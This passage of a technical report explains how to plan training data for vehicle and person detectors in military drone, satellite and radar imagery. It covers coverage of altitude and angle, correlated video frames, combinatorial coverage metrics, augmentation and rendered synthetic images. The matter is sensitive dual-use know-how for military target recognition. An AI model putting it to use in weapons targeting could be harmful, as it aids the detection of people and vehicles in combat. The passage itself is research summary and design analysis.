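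That conclusion leaves open whether CLIP had learned general features or had simply seen plenty of sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches in LAION-400M, a public web collection that researchers use to train their own versions of CLIP. They removed 8.3 million images from a collection of 201 million, so that the rest were no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet's training images are. Accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same score on the standard test would be expected to reach about 14%, so most of the effective robustness survived. They concluded that similar images could not be the main explanation for it.

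A year later, the same group overturned much of this conclusion. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, pointed out that the earlier method removed close matches but left other sketches, paintings and cartoons in place. Such pictures made up at least 6.4% of the remaining images, which is more than ten million. The team therefore trained a classifier to separate photographs from these "renditions" and built training sets with a known mix. The table gives accuracy in per cent for CLIP models trained on 57 million images each:

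| Training images | Tested on photographs | Tested on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing less than a quarter of the training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The relative disadvantage of training on photographs alone was about the same at every dataset size from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not make up for the lack of renditions.

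Fang and colleagues were therefore right that the training images matter most, but much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar pictures came from training on similar ones. Tests with artificial distortions have the same problem. Li, Klein and colleagues note in *LAION-C* (2025) that web collections already contain blurred and heavily compressed images, so a high score on a standard distortion test may reflect training on such images. A military buying a model described as robust to oblique views would need to know whether the model's training set contained them.

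Varied training data can improve accuracy even on a kind of image the training set lacks. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on sets of comparable size and tested them on sketches. Accuracy was 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs, 30.1% after adding paintings, clip art and other styles but no sketches, and 44.3% when the set also contained sketches of the objects in the test. On these figures, the other styles supplied about two fifths of the possible gain, and the rest required sketches of the test objects. Look angle changes gradually, so images from a neighbouring angle may be a better substitute for the missing angle than paintings are for sketches. Shaya's radar results partly support this. Accuracy was highest when the nearest training angle was only 15° away, but it still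 averaged just 57%.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A broad collection can therefore make each example of a rare condition more useful, even when it can't replace those examples.

### Size and variety in satellite pretraining

Developers of models for satellite imagery face the same choice during pretraining, when a foundation model learns from a large collection of images, often without labels. *The View From Space* (2025) points out that developers often pretrain on images from a single optical source, although sensors and observing conditions differ widely.

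In the most direct test of geographical variety, a model pretrained only on Europe surprisingly beat one pretrained on six continents at several tasks. For *Pretrain Where?*, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026) built seven collections of about 700,000 satellite images each. Six covered one continent each, and the seventh drew equally on all six. They pretrained the same model on each collection and tested it on worldwide tasks. At recognising types of site, such as solar farms and swimming pools, the European model got 33% right, the global one 23% and the African one 15%. The European model also beat the global one at estimating population and mapping land cover, and did better on South American sites than the model pretrained on South America.

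To find out why, Kaur and colleagues added three published collections and compared several measures of diversity with average performance across all ten. The correlation was 0.42 for variety of continents, 0.43 for natural regions such as deserts and forests, and 0.30 for land cover, none statistically significant. The correlation for what they call spectral diversity was 0.84. Ten collections are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large.

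Spectral diversity, however, differs from diversity in the sense used here. Kaur and colleagues calculated how widely the pixel values were spread within each image, then averaged the result over the collection, so 700,000 copies of one detailed city scene would score highly. Their result suggests that images with a lot of internal variation are more useful for training than plain ones. It could also explain why the global model was weak despite its geographic variety, since a third of its images came from Africa and Oceania, whose images varied less internally and whose collections produced the two weakest models when used alone.

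Oliver Huidobro, Czerkawski and colleagues (2026), in *MajorTOM*, tried removing repetition instead. They used another model to group 2.2 million satellite image tiles by appearance, then used the groups to select a varied quarter of the collection, with a larger share of rare landscapes and fewer near-duplicates. With the same number of training steps, a model pretrained on this quarter did clearly better than one pretrained on everything in three of nine tests, about the same in five and worse in one. Compared with a model pretrained on a random quarter, it did better in four tests, the same in four and worse in one.

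The wins are more informative than the ties. In five of the nine tests, a model pretrained on 512 random tiles was statistically level with one pretrained on the full collection, so those tests can hardly distinguish a good collection from a poor one. The team also pretrained each model only once, for about 6% of the usual number of steps. The one loss was in mapping crop fields in France. Oliver Huidobro and colleagues suspect that the selection had removed ordinary farmland the task needed. If so, a set can be more varied overall but less suitable for a particular use.

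Both of these experiments used images with pixels 10 metres wide, far too coarse to show vehicles. A project at MITRE, a US research organisation that works for the government, used images closer to military ones. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) assembled more than a million commercial satellite images with a GSD of 0.3 to 1.2 metres. They drew smaller training sets from this collection, balanced by viewing angle, type of sensor, time of day, land cover and other attributes. As the sets grew from 5,000 images to a million, the training loss kept falling, but each increase helped less than the last. Making the model about twenty times larger brought almost no benefit.

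Wickrema and colleagues chose their samples so that a larger set would also cover more variation. Their result shows that the combination of quantity and variation works, but not how much each contributed. They also balanced each attribute separately, so a set could contain many oblique images and many images from every time of day but very few oblique images taken in the early morning.

### Why frames from one flight count for little

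Drone video makes it easy to build a large collection with little variety. At 30 frames per second, 5,000 frames is less than three minutes of flight. The frames show much the same vehicles on the same ground in the same light, so each one adds little to the one before. Oliver Huidobro and colleagues similarly considered repeated satellite images of one place highly redundant, and included images from only one date for about 90% of the places in their collection.

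Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, which they developed for samples that take many people from the same household or village. Suppose that each frame provides one measurement, such as whether a detector finds a particular vehicle, and that any two frames from the same flight have a correlation of ρ. If the m frames of a flight were independent, the variance of their average would be the variance of a single measurement divided by m. Because every frame shares some of its variation with the m − 1 others, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A collection of n frames is therefore worth only this many independent ones:

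effective size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 500,000 frames from 100 flights, m is 5,000. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 500.9 and the effective size is about 1,000. The table shows what happens when the collectors change the number of flights or the number of frames, with ρ still at 0.1:

| Flights | Frames per flight | Total frames | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 998 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 999 |
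| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 917 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 | 9,823 |

Doubling the length of every flight increases the effective size by one frame. Throwing away 98% of the frames reduces the effective size by only 8% and leaves annotators with 490,000 fewer images to label. Spreading the original number of frames over ten times as many flights makes the effective size almost ten times as large. The effective size can never exceed the number of flights divided by ρ, however many frames each flight produces.

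The effective size depends heavily on ρ, and 0.1 is only an illustration. For 500,000 frames from 100 flights, it would be about 9,800 if ρ were 0.01 and 200 if ρ were 0.5. The correlation also differs between properties. If a drone climbs and circles during a flight, its frames may vary widely in altitude and angle while the vehicle, soil and weather stay the same. A model could learn a lot about altitude from those frames but almost nothing about other types of terrain.

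The formula is exact for estimating an average, such as a detector's accuracy on a test set, if every pair of frames in a flight is equally correlated. It is only a rough guide to how much a network learns, because training is not the same as estimating an average, and frames a second apart are more alike than frames a minute apart. It still shows why the number of separate flights, places and days is a more useful description of a training set than the number of images.

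### Where variety stops helping

Varied training data helps mainly along the dimensions that the collectors varied. The SpaceNet model trained on all 27 views of Atlanta worked across a wide range of angles there but failed in Las Vegas. Kempf and colleagues found a similar limit with art styles, where training on a mixture improved results on unseen clip art and sketches but not on very simple line doodles. The doodles seem to have shared too few features with the other pictures for the training to help.

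Adding variety for only some objects can even reduce accuracy on the others. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some objects to a varied training set, accuracy on sketches of the other objects fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned to treat any sketch as one of the objects it had seen in sketches. When they instead added sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Shaya's radar network similarly labelled vehicles missing from the steeper training images as types that were present. A military that adds high-altitude images of trucks but none of tanks therefore risks training its model to label vehicles seen from high altitude as trucks.

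A model trained on all conditions can also perform worse on one of them than a model trained only for that condition, as SpaceNet's all-view model did on very oblique images. Madan and colleagues' networks also became somewhat worse on combinations they had seen in training as variety increased. Some of this loss is unavoidable when the total number of images is fixed, because each condition has fewer images.

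A small network may not have enough weights to learn every condition well. Oliver Huidobro and colleagues cite an earlier project, PhilEO, in which the largest pretraining collection helped only when the model was also made larger. The flat results of Wickrema and colleagues seem to conflict with this, but they are weak evidence about detectors small enough to run on a drone. Their smallest model had 86 million weights, more than ten times as many as YOLOv5s, the compact detector in the ship experiment described earlier.

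Rare conditions are also the hardest to label correctly. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 training images come from high altitude and that annotators mislabel 100 of those. If all the other labels are right, a check of the whole collection will show that 99.9% are correct, even though one in five high-altitude images is mislabelled. Objects that annotators miss are particularly damaging, because training then penalises the detector for finding them.

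Automatic labelling can concentrate such errors in particular places. Wickrema and colleagues took their labels from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, and warn that it is sparse in rural areas and sometimes out of date compared with the images. In response, they used only the more reliable object classes and trained cautiously, but they did not measure how much the errors reduced accuracy in each condition. If the map omits most of the buildings in a remote region, adding more images of that region labelled from the same map would strengthen the model's tendency to ignore buildings there.

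## Planning a training set that covers the conditions

Planning starts with the stated use. Suppose an army wants to find parked trucks in daylight images from a drone that flies at 100 to 1,600 metres, with its camera pointing anywhere between straight down and 60°. Planners list the conditions that this use implies, give each one a range and divide the range into bins:

| Condition | Bins | Number |
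|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 m | 5 |
| Look angle | 0–25°, 25–40°, 40–50°, 50–60° | 4 |
| Camera's compass direction | north, north-east and so on | 8 |
| Season | summer, winter, spring or autumn | 3 |
| Time of day | morning, midday, evening | 3 |
| Terrain | desert, grassland, forest, town | 4 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 5,760 combinations, or cells. If the detector must also distinguish ten types of vehicle, there are 57,600.

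A plan needs to specify which combinations of values it covers, as well as the range for each condition. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives the example of an aircraft's flight envelope, which specifies the allowed combinations of altitude and speed. With the example camera from earlier sections, a 4.5-metre vehicle seen from 1,600 metres at 60° spans about 4 pixels if it lies across the view, and about 2 along the ground if it points away. Below about 5 pixels, Van Etten's car detectors failed mainly because of lost detail, so planners might exclude the steepest look angles at the top altitude, which removes 288 cells from the truck grid.

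Planners can also merge conditions that act through the same cause, which *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) recommends doing before any further analysis. Direction, season and time of day make 72 combinations, but they affect the light mainly through the sun's height and the angle between the sun and the camera. Using three sun heights and four relative directions instead makes 12 combinations, which reduces the grid from 5,760 cells to 960. But season also changes foliage and snow, and keeping it as a separate condition raises the total to 2,880.

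### What to record with each image

Counting the filled cells requires metadata for each image. For this grid, the metadata must include at minimum the height above the ground, the camera's look angle and compass direction, its focal length and pixel pitch, the date, time and coordinates, and the terrain. Height above sea level is a poor substitute for height above the ground, because a drone at 1,000 metres over an 800-metre plateau is 200 metres above the ground. Software can calculate the GSD and the sun's position from these records. Annotators should add each vehicle's type and heading, since an oblique image shows only some of a vehicle's sides.

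A flight number is useful too, because it lets engineers avoid splitting frames from the same flight between the training and test sets. Storing raw numbers is better than storing bins, because a team that records an angle as "37°" rather than "oblique" can redraw its bins later.

### Covering pairs of conditions

Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, reduces the number of cells to fill. Its simplest form requires every pair of values to appear together at least once, so that, for example, each altitude appears with each look angle and each season with each terrain. The truck grid has 295 such pairs, and a single image covers 15 of them. A well-chosen set of 40 cells covers every pair. Fewer cells would not be enough, because the five altitudes and eight directions alone make 40 pairs, and each image covers only one of those.

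Engineers call such a selection a covering array. They can also require every combination of three or more values:

| Values combined | Combinations to cover | Cells needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 295 | 40 |
| 3 | 1,677 | at least 160 |
| 4 | 5,248 | at least 640 |
| 6 | 5,760 | 5,760 |

NIST, the US standards agency, describes an algorithm called IPOG that builds these arrays and lets users rule out impossible combinations.

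A pairwise array includes every pair of conditions and leaves the other conditions free to vary. The method assumes that most failures involve only a few conditions (*TestifAI*, 2026). This assumption has some support in ordinary software, where most faults come from interactions between two, three or four components, according to research cited in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023). If no fault needs more than a given number of conditions to trigger it, testing all combinations of that size gives strong assurance, according to a tutorial from SBA Research (2019).

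A pairwise plan can easily miss lighting effects that depend on three conditions at once. In northern Europe, a camera facing south-east on a winter morning looks towards a low sun. At midday the winter sun is in the south, and on a summer morning it is higher or further north, so the glare depends on direction, season and time together. These conditions form 72 triples, so a pairwise set of 40 cells misses at least 32 of them, possibly including the south-east view on a winter morning. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* shows how coverage can fall as more conditions are combined. A conventionally designed test suite for spacecraft control covered 94% of pairs, 83% of triples and 67% of four-way combinations.

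The number of cells overstates the work needed for better coverage, because some conditions are much easier to vary than others. A drone can capture all 160 combinations of altitude, look angle and direction in one flight. Only the 36 combinations of season, time of day and terrain require separate flights, so 36 flights could fill all 5,760 cells. Twelve well-chosen flights would cover every pair and all but 24 of the 1,677 triples, including every combination of direction, season and time. At 30 seconds per camera position, each flight would last 80 minutes, so crews with small drones would have to split it into several sorties.

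Either plan is only a minimum. If collectors fly only once for each combination of season, time and terrain, the network could learn to recognise particular sites instead of trucks. Extra frames from the same flight add little independent information. Collectors would need to repeat the flights with different vehicles at different places.

Each combination also needs more than one image. In ordinary software, a faulty combination usually fails whenever it occurs, so one test can expose it. A network learns through repetition, and Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that one occurrence may not influence it. DataEval, a software library for checking data sets, uses a rule of thumb that a region of the data needs at least 20 to 50 examples to count as covered. At 20 images per cell, the pairwise set would need 800 images and the full grid 115,200, but 20 may not be enough for a small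 vehicle in a cluttered scene.

### Measuring what is missing

Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations that a data set contains:

combinatorial coverage = combinations in the data set ÷ possible combinations

For deployment, a more relevant figure is the share of the combinations met in use that the training set lacks. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure of this, called set-difference coverage:

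set-difference coverage = combinations in deployment but not in training ÷ combinations in deployment

Despite its name, a high value is bad. A value of 0 means that training contains every combination met in deployment, and 1 means that it contains none. Take a small grid with two altitudes, two views and two seasons, which has 12 possible pairs:

| Set | Altitude | View | Season |
|---|---|---|---|
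| Training | Low | Overhead | Summer |
| Training | Low | Oblique | Summer |
| Training | High | Overhead | Summer |
| Training | Low | Overhead | Winter |
| Deployment | High | Overhead | Winter |
| Deployment | High | Oblique | Winter |

The training images contain 9 of the 12 pairs, so their combinatorial coverage is 0.75. The deployment images contain five pairs, and training lacks three of them: high with oblique, high with winter, and oblique with winter. The set-difference coverage is therefore 0.6, even though each individual value appears in training. Planners can calculate this figure before a mission from the expected altitudes, angles and terrain, without any images of the target area.

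Each combination should include the object's class. Otherwise, high-altitude images of trucks would count as covering high altitude for tanks. *CODEX*, a free tool from the Virginia Tech National Security Institute, offers this as "label-centric" counting.

### How well coverage predicts accuracy

In an early test on overhead imagery, Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, trained a network to tell whether an image contained an aircraft. They used about 22,000 images from Southern California and 10,000 from Northern California. Their conditions were not altitude or angle but 12 measures of colour and brightness, each divided into three bins. Pairing each bin with "plane" or "no plane" gives 72 combinations:

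| | Southern images | Northern images |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations covered | 60 of 72 | 67 of 72 |
| Missing from the other region's images | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

The network trained on southern images got 93% right in the north, short of the team's target of 98%. Lanus and Freeman (2025) report in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that a network trained in the north lost no accuracy in the south. Coverage predicted which transfer would go badly, but with only two regions, a random guess had a 50% chance of being right.

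Cody and colleagues then added 146 northern images that contained missing combinations. Accuracy in the north rose to 96%, compared with 95% after adding the same number of random northern images. When they no longer required each missing combination to include the class, they found 157 images, which raised accuracy to 97%, again compared with 95%. However, the team removed the added images from the test set. If the original network had got all 146 wrong, removing them would by itself have raised its score by about 1.4 points. An easier test could therefore explain all of the first advantage over random images and most of the second.

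A more detailed experiment used handwritten digits. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by its digit, whether the digit has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and where a second network placed it on a map of similar-looking images. The table gives percentages:

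| Rotation | Accuracy | Rotated images' pairs missing from upright ones | Upright images' pairs missing from rotated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95 | 7 | 4 |
| 30° | 75 | 5 | 6 |
| 45° | 44 | 10 | 9 |
| 60° | 27 | 7 | 15 |
| 90° | 17 | 9 | 28 |

The measure a planner would use, in the third column, barely changed while accuracy fell sharply. Only the reverse measure, in the last column, rose steadily as accuracy fell. Without the second network's map, the team found no correlation, because the loop and the amount of ink hardly change when a digit is rotated. Coverage is therefore informative only if the listed conditions include whatever causes the failure.

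It was better at picking out difficult images. At 45°, the network got 18% right on images with at least one missing pair and 49% on the rest. But 49% is still far below its 99% on upright digits, so the network can easily fail on an image even when all of the image's pairs appear in training.

The study closest to the problem of altitude and angle used RarePlanes, a collection of 253 satellite images with about 14,700 labelled aircraft. As Lanus and Freeman describe the design, the team built a test set containing every combination, then repeatedly trained new models with one combination withheld and the size of the training set unchanged. If a model did worse on the withheld combination than on the others, that condition mattered. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) reported the results in a presentation with the same title as the digit study. The table gives p-values, the probability of seeing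 a difference at least this large if withholding the condition had no effect:

| Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome (type of natural region) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Resolution | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Season | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Largest off-nadir angle | 0.64 | 0.24 |

At the usual 0.05 significance level, gaps in biome, hour and resolution affected both scores, gaps in season affected only recall, and gaps in viewing angle affected neither. The viewing-angle result seems to contradict the steep losses in the SpaceNet images of Atlanta, possibly because the angles here varied too little. IQT's *The Machine Learning Utility Manifold for Satellite Imagery* notes that the vast majority of satellite data sets are near-vertical. Aircraft are also low compared with buildings, so they appear to lean less in angled images. The result does not justify dropping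 viewing angle from a plan for oblique drone images, but a military could use the method to find which conditions matter for its own targets before it pays for flights.

Coverage also had mixed success outside imagery. Cody and Freeman compared correctly and incorrectly classified examples from six small data sets, on subjects such as wine and breast cancer. Coverage differed between the two groups in almost every case, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the data set. Part of the difference may reflect the number of examples, since a small group of misclassified examples contains fewer combinations than a large group of correctly classified ones.

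Combining metadata with image appearance may work better. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) compares candidate training sets with a reference set by matching images that have similar metadata, measuring how different they look, and adding a penalty if the mix differs. Its ranking of 19 candidate sets for VisDrone, a collection of drone images, agreed closely with the scores of detectors trained on those sets. A planner could use such a ranking to choose between candidate sets, though it does not predict how accurate a detector will be.

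### How closely to space altitudes and angles

All these measures depend on how wide the bins are. One image at the edge of a bin that is too wide makes the whole range look covered, while bins that are too narrow make collectors pay for nearly identical images.

Altitude bins should grow by a constant ratio, because doubling the altitude halves an object's apparent size whatever the starting height. The truck grid does this, so the length of a 4.5-metre vehicle falls from 135 pixels to 67, 34, 17 and 8. With five equally spaced altitudes (100, 475, 850, 1,225 and 1,600 metres), the first step would shrink the vehicle almost fivefold and the last by less than a quarter. Van Etten's detector lost some accuracy when cars appeared twice as large as in training, so two is probably near the upper limit for the ratio between bins. Flying at varied heights within each bin would narrow the gaps with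 little extra effort.

For optical images, look angles should be spaced more closely in oblique views. The road-mapping model trained on the most overhead view of Atlanta performed well only up to about 25°. Geometry also supports closer spacing at oblique angles, since an object's apparent lean increases by 0.36 of its height between 0° and 20°, but by 0.89 between 40° and 60°. The bins in the truck grid are therefore 25° wide near nadir and 10° wide at the oblique end.

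Radar needs training angles that are closer together. Shaya's networks lost about 30 points of accuracy when the nearest training angle was 15° away. If accuracy falls evenly with distance from the training angle, it drops by about 10 points at 5°. If that loss is acceptable, training angles can be 10° apart, and five would cover the range from 15° to 60°. Accuracy may fall more slowly near the training angle, but only measurements at smaller steps would show this. Radar also needs views from all round the vehicle. MSTAR contains images of each vehicle at steps of about 1°, and the ATRNet-STAR models trained on only one sixth of the circle did badly on the rest.

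Any fixed bins will group some angles that are far apart and separate others that are close. For example, 26° and 39° count as the same angle, while 24° and 26° count as different. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, avoid bins by checking whether each point in the range has enough training examples near it. A planner still has to decide how close an example must be to count, which requires the same measurements as choosing bins does.

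### Spending a limited budget

The first model's errors can guide further collection. The bin with the highest error is not always the best place to spend money, because its images may contain too little detail. A learning curve, which shows how error falls as the number of training images grows, helps distinguish bins that need more images from bins whose images lack detail. Engineers train the model with a quarter of the images in a bin, then with all of them, and compare the errors on separate test images.

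A simple model of the curve is:

error = floor + constant ÷ √(number of images)

The floor is the error that more images cannot remove. Quadrupling the images halves the rest, so under this model the removable error that remains equals the drop between the two training runs. Here is an invented example:

| Altitude | Images | Error with a quarter of them | Error with all | Floor | Error with 1,000 more | Share of deployment | Cut in overall error |
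|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,400 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.097 | 30% | 0.001 |
| High | 400 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 60% | 0.11 |
| Very high | 400 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 10% | 0.005 |

The very high bin has the largest error, but adding 1,000 images helps over twenty times as much in the high bin. At very high altitude, a longer lens would help more. If the cost per image differs between bins, planners can divide the last column by that cost. Real curves are noisier and may not follow a square root, so a team would want more than two points per curve and several training runs per point.

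The same reasoning applies to labelling, which often costs more than flying. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses missing combinations to choose which images annotators should label next. In the digit study, however, accuracy did not improve when Cody and colleagues retrained their network only on rotated images with missing pairs, and it fell when they mixed such images into a random sample. Drawing extra images from the wider regions around the gaps did help. They suspect that the images with missing pairs were odd cases, and that the network learned little from them about ordinary ones. A team that has no winter images should therefore collect a normal range of them rather than only unusual ones.

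Planners also have to decide how common each condition should be. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that the plan must specify the frequencies of conditions as well as list them all. But a training set that copies the frequencies of deployment may contain almost no examples of a rare, important combination. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) therefore first matches the expected frequencies and then fills in missing combinations. The order matters because adding images to correct the frequencies changes which combinations are present.

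Training teams have another option, which is to collect extra images of rare conditions and correct the proportions with weights:

weight = share in deployment ÷ share in training

In the earlier example, the training images are 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high altitude, but the deployment images are 10%, 30% and 60%, so the weights are 0.125, 2 and 12. The training software multiplies each image's loss by its weight, so the high-altitude images supply 60% of the total weight. If there are only 500 of them, the network may memorise them, and one wrong label at high altitude counts as much as 96 at low altitude. Even perfectly balanced data may not give the best performance. In a pilot study of simpler algorithms, Lanus, Lee and colleagues found that uneven frequencies sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and that adding more data did not always reverse the drop. Weighting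 also cannot fill an empty cell, which needs either a new flight or a simulated image.

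## Filling gaps with altered and simulated images

The cheapest way to fill an empty cell is augmentation, which means making extra training images by altering existing ones. Training software usually alters each image afresh on every pass, so the network rarely gets exactly the same picture twice. It moves the boxes by the same rule as the pixels, so nobody has to label the results. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, divide the basic changes into photometric ones, which alter brightness, sharpness or noise, and geometric ones, which move the pixels:

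| Change | What it imitates | What stays wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging or shrinking | Objects of another size | Detail, blur and noise do not match another altitude |
| Rotating in the plane | Another heading, if the camera points straight down | Shadows turn with the vehicle |
| Adding blur or noise | Movement, a poorer lens or weak light | Little, if the amounts match a real camera |
| Changing brightness or contrast | Stronger or weaker light, thin haze | Shadows keep their length and direction |

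Rotating a midday image from northern Europe by 180° makes the shadows point south, which never happens there at midday. This may do little harm, and could even stop the network from relying on shadows. Rotating an oblique image only simulates a camera rolled to one side, because the same side of the vehicle remains in view.

### Why one photograph cannot supply a new viewpoint

Software can squeeze an overhead image to half its length, which is how flat ground would look from 60° off vertical. This works well for road markings but not for a truck, because the overhead image doesn't show the truck's sides or record how high each point is.

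Radar images allow slightly more. *Sparse Signal Models for Data Augmentation in Deep Learning ATR* (Agarwal, Sugavanam and Ertin, 2020) represents each vehicle as a small number of reflecting points whose strength changes smoothly with the radar's compass direction. The researchers fitted this model to each MSTAR image, then calculated how the vehicle would look from slightly to either side. When the training set was cut to one thirty-second of its size, adding these images led to over 42% fewer test errors than simple flips and shifts. The method works only close to the original direction, because a reflection soon fades as the radar moves round. It also assumes that small changes in depression angle have no effect, so it cannot turn a 15° image into a 60° one.

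### Why shrinking an image is not the same as flying higher

Suppose a team wants to imitate an altitude of 500 metres using images taken at 100 metres with the same camera. Averaging each block of 5 by 5 pixels makes the vehicles the right size, but it also reduces random noise to a fifth, since each new pixel averages the noise in 25 old ones. Images actually taken at 500 metres would have about as much noise per pixel as those taken at 100 metres, because each pixel covers 25 times as much ground but collects only a twenty-fifth as much light from each patch.

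Shrinking an image also gives it the wrong blur. If the lens spreads each point of light over 1.5 pixels, it does so at any altitude, but shrinking the image fivefold reduces the spot to 0.3 pixels. The shrunken image is therefore sharper than a real one taken from higher up. It also has less noise and lacks the extra haze. A better imitation blurs the original to match the lens at the new scale, then averages the pixels, then adds haze and noise.

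Even then, the perspective is slightly wrong. A vehicle 50 metres to one side of the drone appears at a look angle of 27° from 100 metres up, but at 6° from 500 metres, so the shrunken image shows more of the vehicle's side than a real image from 500 metres would. Shrinking works best for objects near the centre of a downward-pointing camera's view.

### Rendering images from three-dimensional models

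Simulation can supply views that nobody has photographed. Artists or engineers build a three-dimensional model of the target and place it in a virtual scene with terrain and sunlight. A script moves a virtual camera along a path, and rendering software calculates the colour of each pixel from the light and the surfaces. The software can also produce a mask, a second image that marks each object's pixels with its own number. Another script draws the tightest box around each set of numbered pixels. The labels are exact, and the program can record the camera's position and angle with every image.

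The US Army Research Laboratory's Archangel data set lets researchers compare such images with real ones taken under similar conditions. Shen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Archangel*, describe three parts, in which people, mannequins or rendered figures stand, kneel or lie prone while a camera circles them:

| | Real people | Mannequins | Rendered figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 41,400 | 178,800 | 4.4 million |
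| Altitude, in 5 m steps | 15–50 m | 15–50 m | 5–80 m |
| Radius of circle, in 5 m steps | 20–50 m | 15–50 m | 5–80 m |
| Camera's field of view | 45° | 120° | 22.5° |

The team used mannequins partly because of safety rules at the test site and partly because people find it hard to hold a squat for long. In the rendered images, the look angle, whose tangent is the radius divided by the altitude, ranges from 4° (almost straight down) to 86° (almost level with the ground).

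The 4,423,680 images cover every combination of eight characters, three poses, 16 altitudes, 16 radii, 180 directions and four sun angles. They sample altitude and angle very thoroughly but show only eight characters and one desert landscape.

### What the rendered figures added

Shen and colleagues started with three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector, already trained on COCO's ground-level photographs. About 85% of the people in COCO are standing, and the detectors were much better at finding standing people than prone ones. The team trained the detectors further on images of mannequins, rendered figures or both, and tested them on 4,100 frames of real people.

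Training on more mannequin frames improved results on other mannequin frames, but using too many lowered scores on real people, a drop that a test on held-out mannequins would not have shown. The team thinks the detectors had begun to learn features specific to the mannequin set.

The team next added 4,600 rendered images, all showing the same character. Every model got better at detecting prone figures, but the two larger models got worse at detecting standing and kneeling people, especially when there were few mannequin frames. The smallest mannequin set had about 360 frames, so the rendered images outnumbered them by almost 13 to one. When the team used equal numbers of each, the harm shrank or disappeared.

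Training on this balanced mix raised the smallest detector's AP50 on real people by about 30 points. The baseline detector was trained only on COCO, so this gain comes from the mannequins and the rendered figures together. The rendered figures' own contribution is clearer from a separate experiment, in which removing the prone figures from the rendered set sharply reduced scores on prone people, while removing the standing or kneeling ones changed little. The rendered images were therefore most useful for the prone pose, which was rare in the original photographs.

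According to the records of altitude and radius, the smallest detector originally did well at low altitude and failed at high altitude. Training on a few mannequin frames improved it at longer distances but made it worse at close range, apparently because the wide lens made most mannequins look tiny. Adding the rendered figures, which covered a wider range of distances, prevented that loss, but detection of kneeling people from far away barely improved.

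### Simulated aircraft in satellite images

Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues (2020), in *RarePlanes*, tested simulation on satellite images. To accompany the 253 real scenes described in the previous section, they rendered 50,000 images of 15 airports, containing about 630,000 aircraft. The simulator varied the weather, vegetation, sunlight and time of day, with a GSD of 0.3 metres and look angles from 5° to 30°. The table gives the scores of a Faster R-CNN detector on real images, averaged over five training runs. In the harder task, the detector also had to sort civil transport aircraft into three sizes:

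| Training images | Find aircraft, AP | Find aircraft, AP50 | Sort by size, AP | Sort by size, AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 73.3 | 96.8 | 68.2 | 92.2 |
| Synthetic | 54.9 | 87.0 | 35.9 | 59.1 |
| Synthetic, then about 10% of the real set | 69.2 | 95.3 | 63.1 | 89.2 |

Training only on synthetic images lowered AP50 by 10 points for detecting aircraft and by 33 for classifying them. It may similarly reduce accuracy in recognising a particular model of tank. The synthetic-only detector also misclassified snow patches, ground markings and airport vehicles as aircraft, which suggests the virtual airports lacked some of the clutter of real ones.

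Adding a tenth of the real images recovered most of the loss. Shermeyer and colleagues conclude that synthetic images greatly reduce the need for real ones, but they did not report results for a detector trained on that tenth alone. Such a detector might have scored nearly as well, so it is unclear from this experiment how much the 45,000 synthetic training images contributed. The real images were also all taken within 30° of straight down, so the results do not cover steeply oblique views.

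### Simulated radar

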